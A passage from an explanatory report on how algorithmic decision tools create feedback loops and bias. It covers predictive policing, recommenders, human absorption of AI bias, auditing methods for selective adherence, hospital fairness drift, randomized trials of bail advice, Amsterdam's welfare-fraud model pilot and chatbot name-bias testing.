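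A prediction can still be accurate when people act on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount a proof from the 1950s by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and by Herbert Simon. It shows that if the outcome responds to the prediction without sudden jumps, at least one prediction will come true even after people act on it.

Suppose two groups of borrowers, one with savings and one without, would each default 5% of the time at the lowest interest rate. The bank raises the rate as predicted risk rises. Through the higher rate, each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point of actual risk for borrowers with savings and three quarters of a point for those without. A prediction of 10% then comes true for the first group (5 + 0.5 × 10), and a prediction of 20% comes true for the second (5 + 0.75 × 20). The bank's model would be exactly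 right about both groups, although they differed only in how well they could absorb a higher rate.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is possible no matter how the predictions influence the data, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. A system's accuracy after deployment is therefore weak evidence that it is unbiased.

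Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces, and they compare this state to an echo chamber. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model if changes to the model have a small enough effect on the data. The release example meets this condition because each round carries over only 70% of a change in the recommendations. Its end state of 67% and 17% is stable, yet a tool that recommended release equally often for both groups would produce a much smaller gap.

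### Predictive policing

The best-known model of a feedback loop through data concerns software that tells police where to patrol. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues imagine one officer, two neighborhoods and an urn of balls, with a color for each neighborhood. Each day, the color of a ball drawn from the urn determines where the officer goes. The ball goes back, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same color goes in too.

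If both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the share of patrols settles at a value that depends on chance and on how many balls each neighborhood starts with, so the system never detects that the rates are equal. If an officer would find a crime on 10% of visits to one neighborhood and 11% of visits to the other, the second eventually gets every patrol, although allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give it only 52%. The error arises because the number of crimes officers find depends on how often they visit as well as on how much crime there is.

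This shift can take a very long time. Starting from one ball of each color and leaving luck aside, the second neighborhood would need more than 30 billion recorded crimes to reach 90% of patrols. Because the crime rates are so similar, early luck would matter far more than the real difference between them. Patrols shift faster if the rates differ more or if the software discards old records.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols with data from Oakland, California. Police had recorded 609 incidents in one area and 7 in another, although drug use estimated from health surveys was about 3.7 and 2.4 incidents a day. Allocating patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 61% of them to the first area, but the simulation eventually sent nearly all of them there. Including residents' reports reduced the error but did not remove it, even though the simulation assumed that residents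 reported crime at its true rate. A simulation of PredPol, a commercial program, gave results that varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right rates.

This is good evidence that such a loop can occur, but no police force took part, so it does not show how large the effect has been in any city. If the loop did occur, people in the more heavily patrolled area would be arrested more often for the same conduct, which is a systematic and unfair disadvantage.

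### Recommenders that learn from their followers

Online shops and streaming services learn from what users click, watch and buy, and many of those choices now follow an AI suggestion. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) prove that when a platform repeatedly retrains on a mixture of independent choices and choices shaped by the previous model, its recommendations concentrate on fewer options. They warn that rarely chosen items can disappear first. That would disadvantage users with unusual tastes and the people who sell to them.

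The proof establishes the direction of the change, but the size depends on how many choices remain independent of the AI. Han and colleagues measure concentration by the chance that two recommendations drawn at random are the same. With ten equally popular options, this chance starts at 10%. If the platform learns from 1,000 choices in each round, their equations imply that the chance levels off at 10.1% when half the choices follow the AI, 10.5% when nine in ten do, and 14.3% when 99 in 100 do.

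These increases are small because chance is their only cause in this part of the model. If few people happen to pick an option in one round, it gets fewer recommendations in the next. A platform that always showed its top suggestion would probably narrow faster. Han and colleagues did not test any of this on a real platform.

A recommender can also change how users rate things they have already tried. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people first saw a predicted rating that the researchers had raised or lowered. After trying the item, participants gave ratings that were shifted in the same direction. Platforms treat such ratings as users' true preferences and retrain on them, so a mistaken prediction can influence users' judgment and lead to ratings that seem to confirm it.

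### People who absorb a system's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) directly studied how AI changes its users' judgment. In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second per set and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

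The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were unreliable. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with the same 3-point tilt, its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with that tilt, it classified every set as sad. If nothing else predicts the answer, always guessing the more common one is right most often.

Another 50 people then did the task with the biased network. They answered each set before seeing the network's answer, so copying could not explain a change in their first answers. Their rate of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% before they used the network to an average of 56.3% with it, reaching 61.4% in the last block of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change. When participants believed the network was a person, the rate rose less, to 55.3% in the last block, so both the network's stronger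 bias and its label as an AI seem to have contributed.

A later experiment tested a social judgment, which can disadvantage people in a way that misjudging a face does not. One hundred people repeatedly chose which of six people, who differed in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and Glickman and Sharot found the effect again in a follow-up. However, some participants may have treated the pictures as a hint about the expected answer, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

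Using an algorithm can make people's own judgments more biased or more accurate. In a task about moving dots, an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points shifted people's own estimates by about 2 points, while an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The participants underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which biased outputs shape people's decisions, and those decisions become training data for the next model. Glickman and Sharot tested one pass through this loop, from people to a network and back to people. They did not train another network on the last participants' answers, so their experiments do not show whether the bias would keep growing.

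### Errors that outlast the AI

People who absorb a system's bias may keep it after the system is switched off. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, using an invented disease. Participants classified pictures of tissue by whether they contained more dark or more light cells, which is easy for people working alone. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 pictures but was always wrong about those with 40% dark cells. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

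The same researchers repeated the experiment with a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes (Vicente and Matute, 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*). This time the AI was always wrong about pictures with 60% dark cells. The table shows how often people misclassified pictures of the type that the AI got wrong.

| | First phase (AI on for assisted groups) | Second phase (no AI) |
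|---|---|---|
| 2023, assisted | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, never assisted | 6% | 5% |
| 2026, assisted without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, assisted with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| 2026, never assisted | 4% | 6% |

These experiments had 199 and 243 participants. In both, people who had used the AI without a warning went on making significantly more of its errors than people who had never used it. In the 2023 paper, they also tended to classify ambiguous pictures, with equal numbers of dark and light cells, in the direction of the AI's bias. The replication strengthens the basic finding, although the same researchers ran it with nearly the same task. The second phase followed the first within minutes, so the results do not support the 2023 paper's claim of a long-term influence. Students and online volunteers may also be easier to mislead than doctors who know a real disease.

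The effect of the warning was less certain. In the experiment in the table, the 9-point difference between the warned and unwarned groups after the AI was gone was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment in the 2026 paper, with 198 people, found a larger benefit, with error rates in the second phase of about 14% with the warning and 28% without it. Knowing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to prevent errors, since more than 80% of the assisted participants in the larger experiment said they had noticed some of its mistakes.

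### What interrupts the loops

The most direct remedy for the loop through data is to stop treating users' decisions as correct answers. In the worked example, trying to do this by deleting every case in which a judge overrode the tool would be worse than doing nothing. The remaining cases would be those in which judges agreed with the tool, and judges agreed with "detain" recommendations more often for group B. After one round, the tool would recommend release for 72% of group A and 65% of group B. In the long run, it would recommend release for everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

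It is better to keep all the cases, record the overrides separately, and base the training labels on what later happened. Overrides that turned out well can still reveal facts the tool should use, as the Allegheny screeners' corrections might have done.

Randomized exposure can supply some of the outcomes that are missing for people who were refused loans or detained. A bank could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. The bank would bear most of the cost. A court has less freedom to experiment, because a mistaken release can hurt someone else and a random detention would be indefensible.

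Collecting some data at random may not remove the bias if the system also trains on the rest. Suppose police tossed a coin to decide where to send a tenth of their patrols, but still trained the software on every crime they found. In the urn model with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the second neighborhood would end up with about 70% of recorded crime, though its true share is 52%. Training only on crimes found by the random patrols would remove the distortion but leave little data.

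Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that also uses the other patrols. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the software discards 90% of the crimes officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. With equal crime rates, officers might find 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second, and the software would keep 9 from each. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the right proportions. The correction assumes that an officer is equally good at finding crime in both areas, so it would fail if police looked harder in one of them.

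Adomavicius and colleagues describe a similar correction for recommenders, which gives more weight to ratings that the platform was unlikely to observe. Weighting cannot correct a rating that changed because the user saw the platform's prediction. To avoid this influence, a platform could hide its predicted ratings from a random group of users and learn from the ratings they give.

The feedback loop that runs through people is harder to interrupt. In Vicente and Matute's 2023 study, practicing without the AI first did not protect participants, whose error rate on the critical pictures rose from 7% to 37% once the AI was on. Telling people how each case turned out made Green and Chen's participants less accurate. Reports that cover many cases might work better, but none of these experiments tested them.

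An office could also have some randomly chosen staff work without the tool for a time. Comparing their decisions with their colleagues' would show how far the tool had shifted the colleagues' judgment, provided that the staff working without it had not already been influenced by it.

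## Detecting bias in records of decisions

An organization that records every override and its outcome, as safe retraining requires, already has much of what it needs to detect selective adherence. It can compare how often staff follow the same kind of recommendation for different groups, then look for other explanations of any difference. The comparison is simple arithmetic, but collecting enough cases can take years, and the organization never learns some of the outcomes.

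### What to log

If a case system stores only final decisions, an organization can see that two groups fared differently, but not whether the tool or its users caused the difference. Separating these causes requires more information about each case.

| What to log | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| The recommendation, the score and the tool's version | Whether the tool treated the groups alike, before and after each update |
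| Whether and when the user opened the recommendation | Whether the advice could have had any influence |
| The user's own view beforehand | Whether the advice changed the user's mind |
| The decision, who made it and the reason for any override | Whether a gap arises within each person's cases or between people |
| The group of the person concerned | Whether any of these results differ by group |
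| The later outcome | Whether the overrides turned out well |

An unopened recommendation will often match the decision by coincidence, so those cases belong in a separate count.

The user's own view takes the most effort to collect, because staff have to enter a provisional decision before the system displays its advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used a procedure like this. An office could save time by requiring this step in only a random tenth of cases. The step may also change the behavior the office wants to measure. When Green and Chen had participants commit to an estimate before seeing the score, the racial gap in the score's influence shrank.

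### Four gaps and their likely causes

The organization can use these records to calculate four gaps between groups. The recommendation gap is the difference in how often the tool recommended the favorable action. The adherence gap is the difference in how often decision-makers followed the tool's advice. It needs to be calculated separately for favorable and unfavorable advice, because opposite gaps can cancel out in an overall override rate. The decision gap is the difference in how often people received the favorable decision, and the outcome gap is the difference in what happened afterwards, such as the share of borrowers who repaid.

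| Recommendations | Adherence | Decisions | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | Equal | Unequal | The tool is biased, or the groups really differ |
| Equal | Unequal, even within each user's cases | Unequal | Users follow the tool selectively, or they correct errors that it makes about one group |
| Equal | Unequal overall, but equal within each user's cases | Unequal | Users who follow the tool less see more of one group |
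| Unequal | Unequal | Equal | Overrides cancel out the tool's gap |
| Equal | Equal | Equal, but outcomes differ | The tool is less accurate for one group, or the same decision helps that group less |

These patterns do not prove bias. An adherence gap can arise, for instance, because one group has more borderline cases. Suppose loan officers override 25% of recommendations when the score is close to the cutoff and 5% of the rest, regardless of the applicant's group. If half of group B's scores are close to the cutoff but only a fifth of group A's are, officers will override 15% of recommendations for group B and 9% for group A. The organization should therefore compare applicants with similar scores before it suspects officers of selective adherence.

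If the gap remains, the next step is to compare repayment among the applicants who were approved. Suppose that, when the tool advises approval, officers refuse applicants from group B more often than those from group A. These refusals may be justified if the tool underestimates group B's risk. In that case, the group B applicants whom officers did approve might default more often than similar applicants from group A. But equal default rates would not prove the refusals unfair, because officers might have refused exactly the riskiest group B applicants, and the rest might repay as well as anyone else.

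### How many cases it takes

A real adherence gap is easy to miss in a small office. The usual approximation for the number of cases needed from each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two adherence rates. The factor 7.85 reflects two common choices. With a 5% two-sided test, the office will raise a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no gap. With 80% power, it will detect a gap of the stated size four times out of five.

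| True adherence rates | Cases needed per group | Time needed if the smaller group supplies 10 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | about 200 | 20 months |
| 90% and 85% | about 680 | almost 6 years |
| 90% and 87% | about 1,800 | about 15 years |

The 200 cases from each group must all be ones in which the tool gave the same kind of recommendation. If it advises release for 70% of defendants, a court needs about 285 defendants from each group to obtain 200 recommendations for release.

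The wait is shorter if the larger group supplies far more cases, since the court then knows that group's rate almost exactly. If the smaller group has the lower rate, the court needs about 125 cases from it to detect the 10-point gap and about 990 to detect the 3-point gap. Collecting 990 cases would still take about eight years, and few tools stay unchanged for that long.

An office that cannot wait for more cases should at least report its margin of error. With 50 cases per group and observed rates of 90% and 80%, the first group's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24 points higher than the second's to 4 points lower. A test on so few cases would detect a real 10-point gap less than a third of the time, so a result of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that no such gap exists.

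Pooling records from several offices helps, but it can hide a problem at one of them. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If a single judge hears most of group B's cases, that judge's habits could explain the whole gap, and more cases from the same judge would not settle the question. It is quicker to give staff invented files that differ only in the person's group, as experimenters do, but staff may behave better when they suspect a test.

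### Looking at the data more than once

Few managers will wait 20 months before looking at the results. But an office that tests each month's new cases for bias at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, even if its staff treat everyone alike.

One correction for repeated testing is to make each test stricter than the last, with a threshold of 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. The chance of ever raising a false alarm then stays below 5%. By the sixth test, however, the threshold is below 0.1%, which makes a gap that opens later very hard to detect.

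Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a better method, designed for checking the output of models. It also works for adherence. Imagine a skeptic who starts with $1 and suspects that judges follow "release" recommendations more readily for group A. In each round, she takes the next such case from each group and stakes part of her money before learning what the judges did. If she stakes 20%, the rules are as follows:

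- If the judges followed the advice for group A but not for group B, her money grows by 20%.
- If they followed it for group B but not for group A, it shrinks by 20%.
- If they treated both cases the same way, it does not change.

If the adherence rates are equal, the bettor is as likely to win as to lose, and the chance that she will ever turn $1 into $20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check her total after every case and raise the alarm when it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long the audit lasts.

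If the true rates are 90% and 80%, the skeptic wins 18% of rounds and loses 8%. With the best possible stake, about 38% of her money, she would need about 150 rounds on average to reach $20. With rates of 90% and 87%, and the best stake for those rates, she would need about 1,350. A real auditor does not know the best stake in advance and has to adjust it along the way, which takes longer. With this method, an auditor can check the results often without penalty, but small gaps still require a lot of data.

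Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on stored data about credit, insurance and the US census. Repeated tests without a correction raised far too many false alarms, while a correction that made each successive test stricter usually took longer than betting to detect a real gap. An auditor can also set a tolerance, so that gaps of less than, say, 2 points don't trigger an alarm. The betting method works when a gap opens partway through an audit, but it may miss one that opens and soon closes.

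*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) is about auditors who query a deployed model and want to reach a verdict with as few queries as possible. This kind of audit can find a recommendation gap but not an adherence gap, because no user takes part.

Control charts, which come from factory quality control, are better suited to detecting when something changed. Suppose a court expects judges to follow at least 85% of "release" recommendations for group B. It keeps a running total, adding 0.85 for each recommendation that a judge overrides and subtracting 0.15 for each one that a judge follows, and never lets the total fall below zero. At 85% adherence, the additions and subtractions balance on average. If adherence drops to 75%, the total climbs by an average of about 0.1 per case until it crosses a preset limit and triggers an alarm. The court needs a separate chart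 for each group to tell whether judges are following the tool selectively or have lost faith in it altogether, which would lower adherence for every group.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Selective labels make it hard to judge whether overrides were justified, because the outcome is visible only for people who received one of the possible decisions. Suppose judges release 80% of a group, and 15% of those released, or 12% of the whole group, miss court. If judges had released everyone, between 12% and 32% of the group would have missed court, depending on how many of the detained 20% would have done so. The range is wider for a group that judges release less often, so the records provide the least information about the people whom selective adherence may harm.

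In their study of bail judges' overrides, Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by comparing strict and lenient judges. Defendants in the city they studied came before bail judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, a judge who releases 70% sees misconduct in 14% of those released, and one who releases 90% sees it in 18%. If the trend continues, a judge who released everyone would see it in 20%. With such estimates, researchers can compare each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate.

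Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. The result held under several ways of extrapolating the trend and was similar across racial and age groups. The method requires many judges, nearly random assignment of cases, and some judges lenient enough that the trend doesn't have to be extrapolated far. A bank with three loan officers could not use it and would have to approve some applicants at random instead.

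### When the records lack the group

An organization may not know its clients' ethnicity or disabilities, because it never asked or because privacy rules restrict what it can store. Some organizations use a proxy, which is a guess based on a surname or an address. Even random errors in the proxy will hide part of a gap between groups. If the true adherence rates of two equally large groups are 90% and 80%, and the proxy misclassifies a fifth of each group, the measured rates will be 88% and 82%. The 10-point gap then appears to be 6 points, and detecting it takes about 550 cases per group instead of 200.

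Non-random errors in a proxy can distort results more than random ones. A loan officer prejudiced against an ethnic group may react to the same surnames that the proxy relies on. The proxy then identifies the members of the group who are easiest to recognize and overstates how badly officers treat the group as a whole. Proxies based on address have a different flaw. In Kentucky, most of the racial gap arose between courts, and a proxy based on the county could make that gap look like unequal treatment by individual judges.

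Asking people which group they belong to is better than inferring it from a proxy. The organization should explain why it is asking and let people decline. It can keep the answers from staff who decide cases and give them only to whoever analyzes the records. If it has to use a proxy, it should also collect some direct answers to measure how often the proxy is wrong and check whether its errors are related to how staff treated people.

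### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Outcomes can also be misleading when people act on a prediction and prevent the predicted event. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) considers a tool that predicts which patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. Clinicians can respond to a high score by scheduling an early follow-up appointment, which may prevent the return.

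These appointments can create a false gap in accuracy between groups. Suppose the tool flags 100 patients from each group, 40 in each group would return without an appointment, and an appointment halves that risk. Clinicians schedule appointments for 80 of the flagged patients in group A but only 40 of those in group B. About 24 patients from group A and 32 from group B then return. The tool seems less accurate for group A if it is judged by returns alone, although it was equally accurate for both groups and group A benefited more from it. Adjusting the tool to close this gap would leave the difference in appointments unaddressed.

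Evaluators can adjust for differences in care by comparing patients who received the same care, giving more weight to kinds of patient who rarely received it. This requires the records to contain everything that influenced the clinicians' choices, which nobody can verify. The adjustment also becomes harder as clinicians follow the tool more closely, since fewer flagged patients go without an appointment. The alternative is to randomize care, for example by giving flagged patients a high but not certain chance of an appointment.

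Feng and colleagues simulated several monitoring strategies, using both ordinary and randomized data. The strategies tracked the tool's average accuracy, its accuracy in chosen subgroups, or whether its risk estimates were too extreme in any subgroup. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was erratic. It sometimes raised an alarm before the others, but only because the tool's apparent accuracy had already dropped when clinicians began acting on its estimates. Of the strategies that adjusted for treatment, checking for overly extreme estimates detected real changes most reliably.

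Randomized data helped when the change affected patients who received the less common treatment, but slowed detection when it affected those who received the usual one. A hospital may therefore not need to randomize care just to monitor a tool. However, these results come from simulations of a single kind of tool. The preferred strategy can also raise an alarm about a small subgroup for which the tool was never accurate.

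### Fairness drift in hospitals

A tool's performance can also change more for some groups than for others over time. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this fairness drift and defines it as "differential performance drift across subpopulations". An interview participant in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* described a related problem with a model that did well for one group: "when I try it for different sub-groups, then it's not working".

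Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) ran the largest published test, reported in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, on records of 1.7 million operations at US hospitals for veterans. They trained three models on 2013 data to predict whether a patient would die, return to the hospital or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. In a parallel version of the test, they updated a model whenever its risk estimates became less reliable for patients as a whole.

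Without updates, the gap in accuracy between women and men widened for all three models. Updating brought this gap back to about its original size for hospital returns, partly reduced its growth for deaths, and made no difference for pneumonia. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for white patients. Updating made it more accurate for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened.

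Updates could also reopen a gap that had narrowed. The original pneumonia model's risk estimates became less reliable for men, which brought them closer in reliability to the estimates for women. Updating the model helped men more and restored the gap. Davis and colleagues suggest this happened because men made up 91% of the cases, so an update aimed at improving the overall result mostly improved the estimates for men.

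The choice of measure matters as much as the frequency of checks. At the start, the pneumonia model was 9 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but the share of future pneumonia cases it caught was 18 points lower among women. Pneumonia was less common among women, so a model could be right about most of them by predicting that they would stay well. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would conclude that the model worked better for women and would overlook its lower detection rate.

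No clinician used these models, so the study measures changes in the models and patients, not in how people respond to advice. Even with 1.7 million operations, the quarterly samples were too small for Davis and colleagues to analyze racial groups other than Black and white patients.

### Withholding recommendations at random

The strongest way to measure a recommendation's influence is to withhold it in some cases, chosen at random. The cases with and without a recommendation are otherwise different only by chance, so any difference between the decisions that is larger than chance would explain must come from the recommendation. This is easier to justify than randomizing bail or medical care because a person still makes every decision.

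Random withholding also avoids much of the problem of selective labels. Suppose a court shows judges the tool's advice in 1,000 cases and hides it in another 1,000, chosen at random. Without advice, judges release 700 people, of whom 600 return to court. With advice, they release 720, of whom 630 return. Nobody knows how many people in each set would have returned if released, but the number should be about the same in both. The advice therefore led judges to release about 30 more people who would return and about 10 fewer who would not. A court can repeat this comparison for each group to see whether the tool improves judges' decisions more for some groups than for others.

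Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe is the first real-world randomized trial of how risk scores affect judges. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Clerks calculated scores and a recommendation for every newly arrested person, using age and criminal history but not race or sex. The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court. The judge received the scores and recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit.

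The clerks calculated the recommendation in every case, so the researchers could compare the judge's decision with it even when the judge never saw it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for 1,891 cases, which imply these rates.

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with advice to use a signature bond | 85% | 89% |
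| Judge agreed with advice to require cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Judge used a signature bond, whatever the advice | 75% | 74% |

An auditor who had only the cases with advice would find that the judge followed 89% of recommendations for a signature bond. But the judge would have chosen a signature bond in about 85% of those cases anyway, so the advice changed few of those decisions. The advice had more influence when it recommended cash bail. The two shifts nearly canceled out, so the overall share of signature bonds barely moved, and a comparison of overall decisions would have missed the tool's influence.

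The results by group are less certain. Imai and colleagues report suggestive evidence that the advice made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. Women received signature bonds more often than men, by 5 percentage points without the advice and 12 points with it, but the increase could be due to chance. They found little effect on racial differences.

The advice did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, overall or for any racial group or sex. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the tool in every case would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people. These are interim results from the trial's first year. The analysis also treats the decisions as those of a single judge, so it cannot detect differences between judges like those found in Kentucky.

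Randomization reveals the average influence of the advice but not its influence in a particular case. As *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out, when a judge sees the advice and agrees with it, nobody knows what that judge would have decided alone. A judge who sees the scores in half of all cases may also be influenced by them in the other half, much as Vicente and Matute's participants kept making the AI's errors after they no longer had its help. The trial would then underestimate the tool's influence.

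Testing for selective adherence this way takes even more data. Suppose judges would agree with 80% of the "release" recommendations for each group without seeing them, and seeing them raises this to 90% for group A but doesn't change it for group B. To detect that difference, a court needs about 450 cases for each combination of group and condition, or 900 per group. At 10 cases a month from each group, this would take seven and a half years. The method therefore suits a state court system or a large lender better than a single office.

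### Amsterdam's live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city of Amsterdam tried out Smart Check, a model that labeled welfare applications as worth investigating or not. Investigations could involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, and more than half ended without evidence of wrongdoing. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, but not gender, nationality or age.

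The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. In a test on past applications, the original model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly suspected women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than people without Dutch citizenship.

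A different measure of bias would have led to a different conclusion. According to figures in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. In testing, the adjusted model wrongly flagged nearly the same share of both groups. On the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page, the city therefore promised more equal treatment on almost all sensitive characteristics.

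In the live pilot, the adjusted model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city gives a more favorable account on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting fewer false positives than under the old method and an "inconclusive" bias analysis.

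"Inconclusive" reasonably describes the evidence about women and men, because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. Suppose half came from each sex, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a relative difference of 22%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. To detect a gap that size reliably, the city would have needed about 3,200 applications from each sex.

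The pattern has several possible causes besides chance. The city might have overcorrected the model, or the new applicants might have differed from earlier ones. Some of the apparent bias may also have come from the investigators who decided which flags were mistaken, since the city admitted that this judgment was partly subjective and the pilot's errors fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' own.

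The city could have narrowed this down with a randomized pilot that sent half of the applications to the model and half to caseworkers. Investigators would then have checked the flagged applications without knowing who or what had flagged them. They would also have needed to check some applications that nobody had flagged. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city without a comparison, but according to the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed the same applications.

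The project's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, but the alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. His choice was defensible because continuing would have exposed more applicants to mistaken investigations. But it returned screening to caseworkers who, according to the city's analysis, were already more likely to wrongly suspect women and Dutch nationals.

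Lighthouse Reports also found that full-time parents were more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that the adjustment for nationality had widened this gap. The city had not noticed, because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

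## Finding unforeseen needs in live use, and who must look

A fairness measure can reveal gaps only in the harms and between the groups that someone chose to measure. Amsterdam, for example, failed to check results for parents. To find other needs, developers can study what people type into a system, collect complaints, or ask the people it is most likely to harm to test it. These methods can find problems that nobody listed, but they depend on people who keep using the system and speak up when it fails them.

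### Replaying real conversations under different names

ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the name changes the answers. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, took the opening messages of real conversations and had the company's models answer each one for users whose names suggested different genders or races. The message stayed the same, so any consistent difference between the answers had to come from the name. The final collection held 1.1 million messages.

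A single pair of answers is weak evidence of bias, because answers also vary by chance. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. A woman who gets the education answer might have got the engineering answer on the next try. The researchers therefore had another model, GPT-4o, judge whether each pair of answers fitted a harmful stereotype, and subtracted the number of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the number that fitted it.

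On a random sample of English messages, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. When users asked for a story, the rate was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, but below 1% for the others. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or race in the quality of the answers, such as their accuracy. Small rates still matter for a service this large. If 100 million conversations a day drew on a stored name, a rate of 0.01% would produce 10,000 stereotyped answers a day.

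The results for race are less certain than those for gender. The researchers compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of human raters, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Agreement was 0.86 for gender stereotypes but 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users.

Even with a better judge, the method could not detect harm that comes from what different people ask or how they write, because it holds the message fixed. It also doesn't show whether the same answer suits everyone equally well. A chatbot that told every user to eat less salt would get a perfect score, even though this advice could harm people with Addison's disease. Names are an imperfect guide to who users are, too. Eloundou and colleagues cite a survey in which 19% of job applicants had changed their names because they feared discrimination, so names may fail to identify the users with most reason to worry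 about it.

Tests of name bias on invented tasks have given conflicting results. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models fill in blanks with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models more often chose names that were white, older, popular and less stereotypically male, but this pattern depended heavily on the sentence. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran that covered hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the replication's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants mattered about as much as the name. A developer that wants to know how its own users fare should therefore replay their messages rather than rely on a single invented task.

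### Sorting a million conversations by topic

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that, unlike a name test, doesn't need a list of groups before it starts. Anthropic built it to find patterns in people's conversations with its Claude models without having staff read them. An AI model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar topics getting similar numbers, and groups the summaries whose numbers are close. A model then gives each group of summaries a title and removes any group whose description contains private information. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

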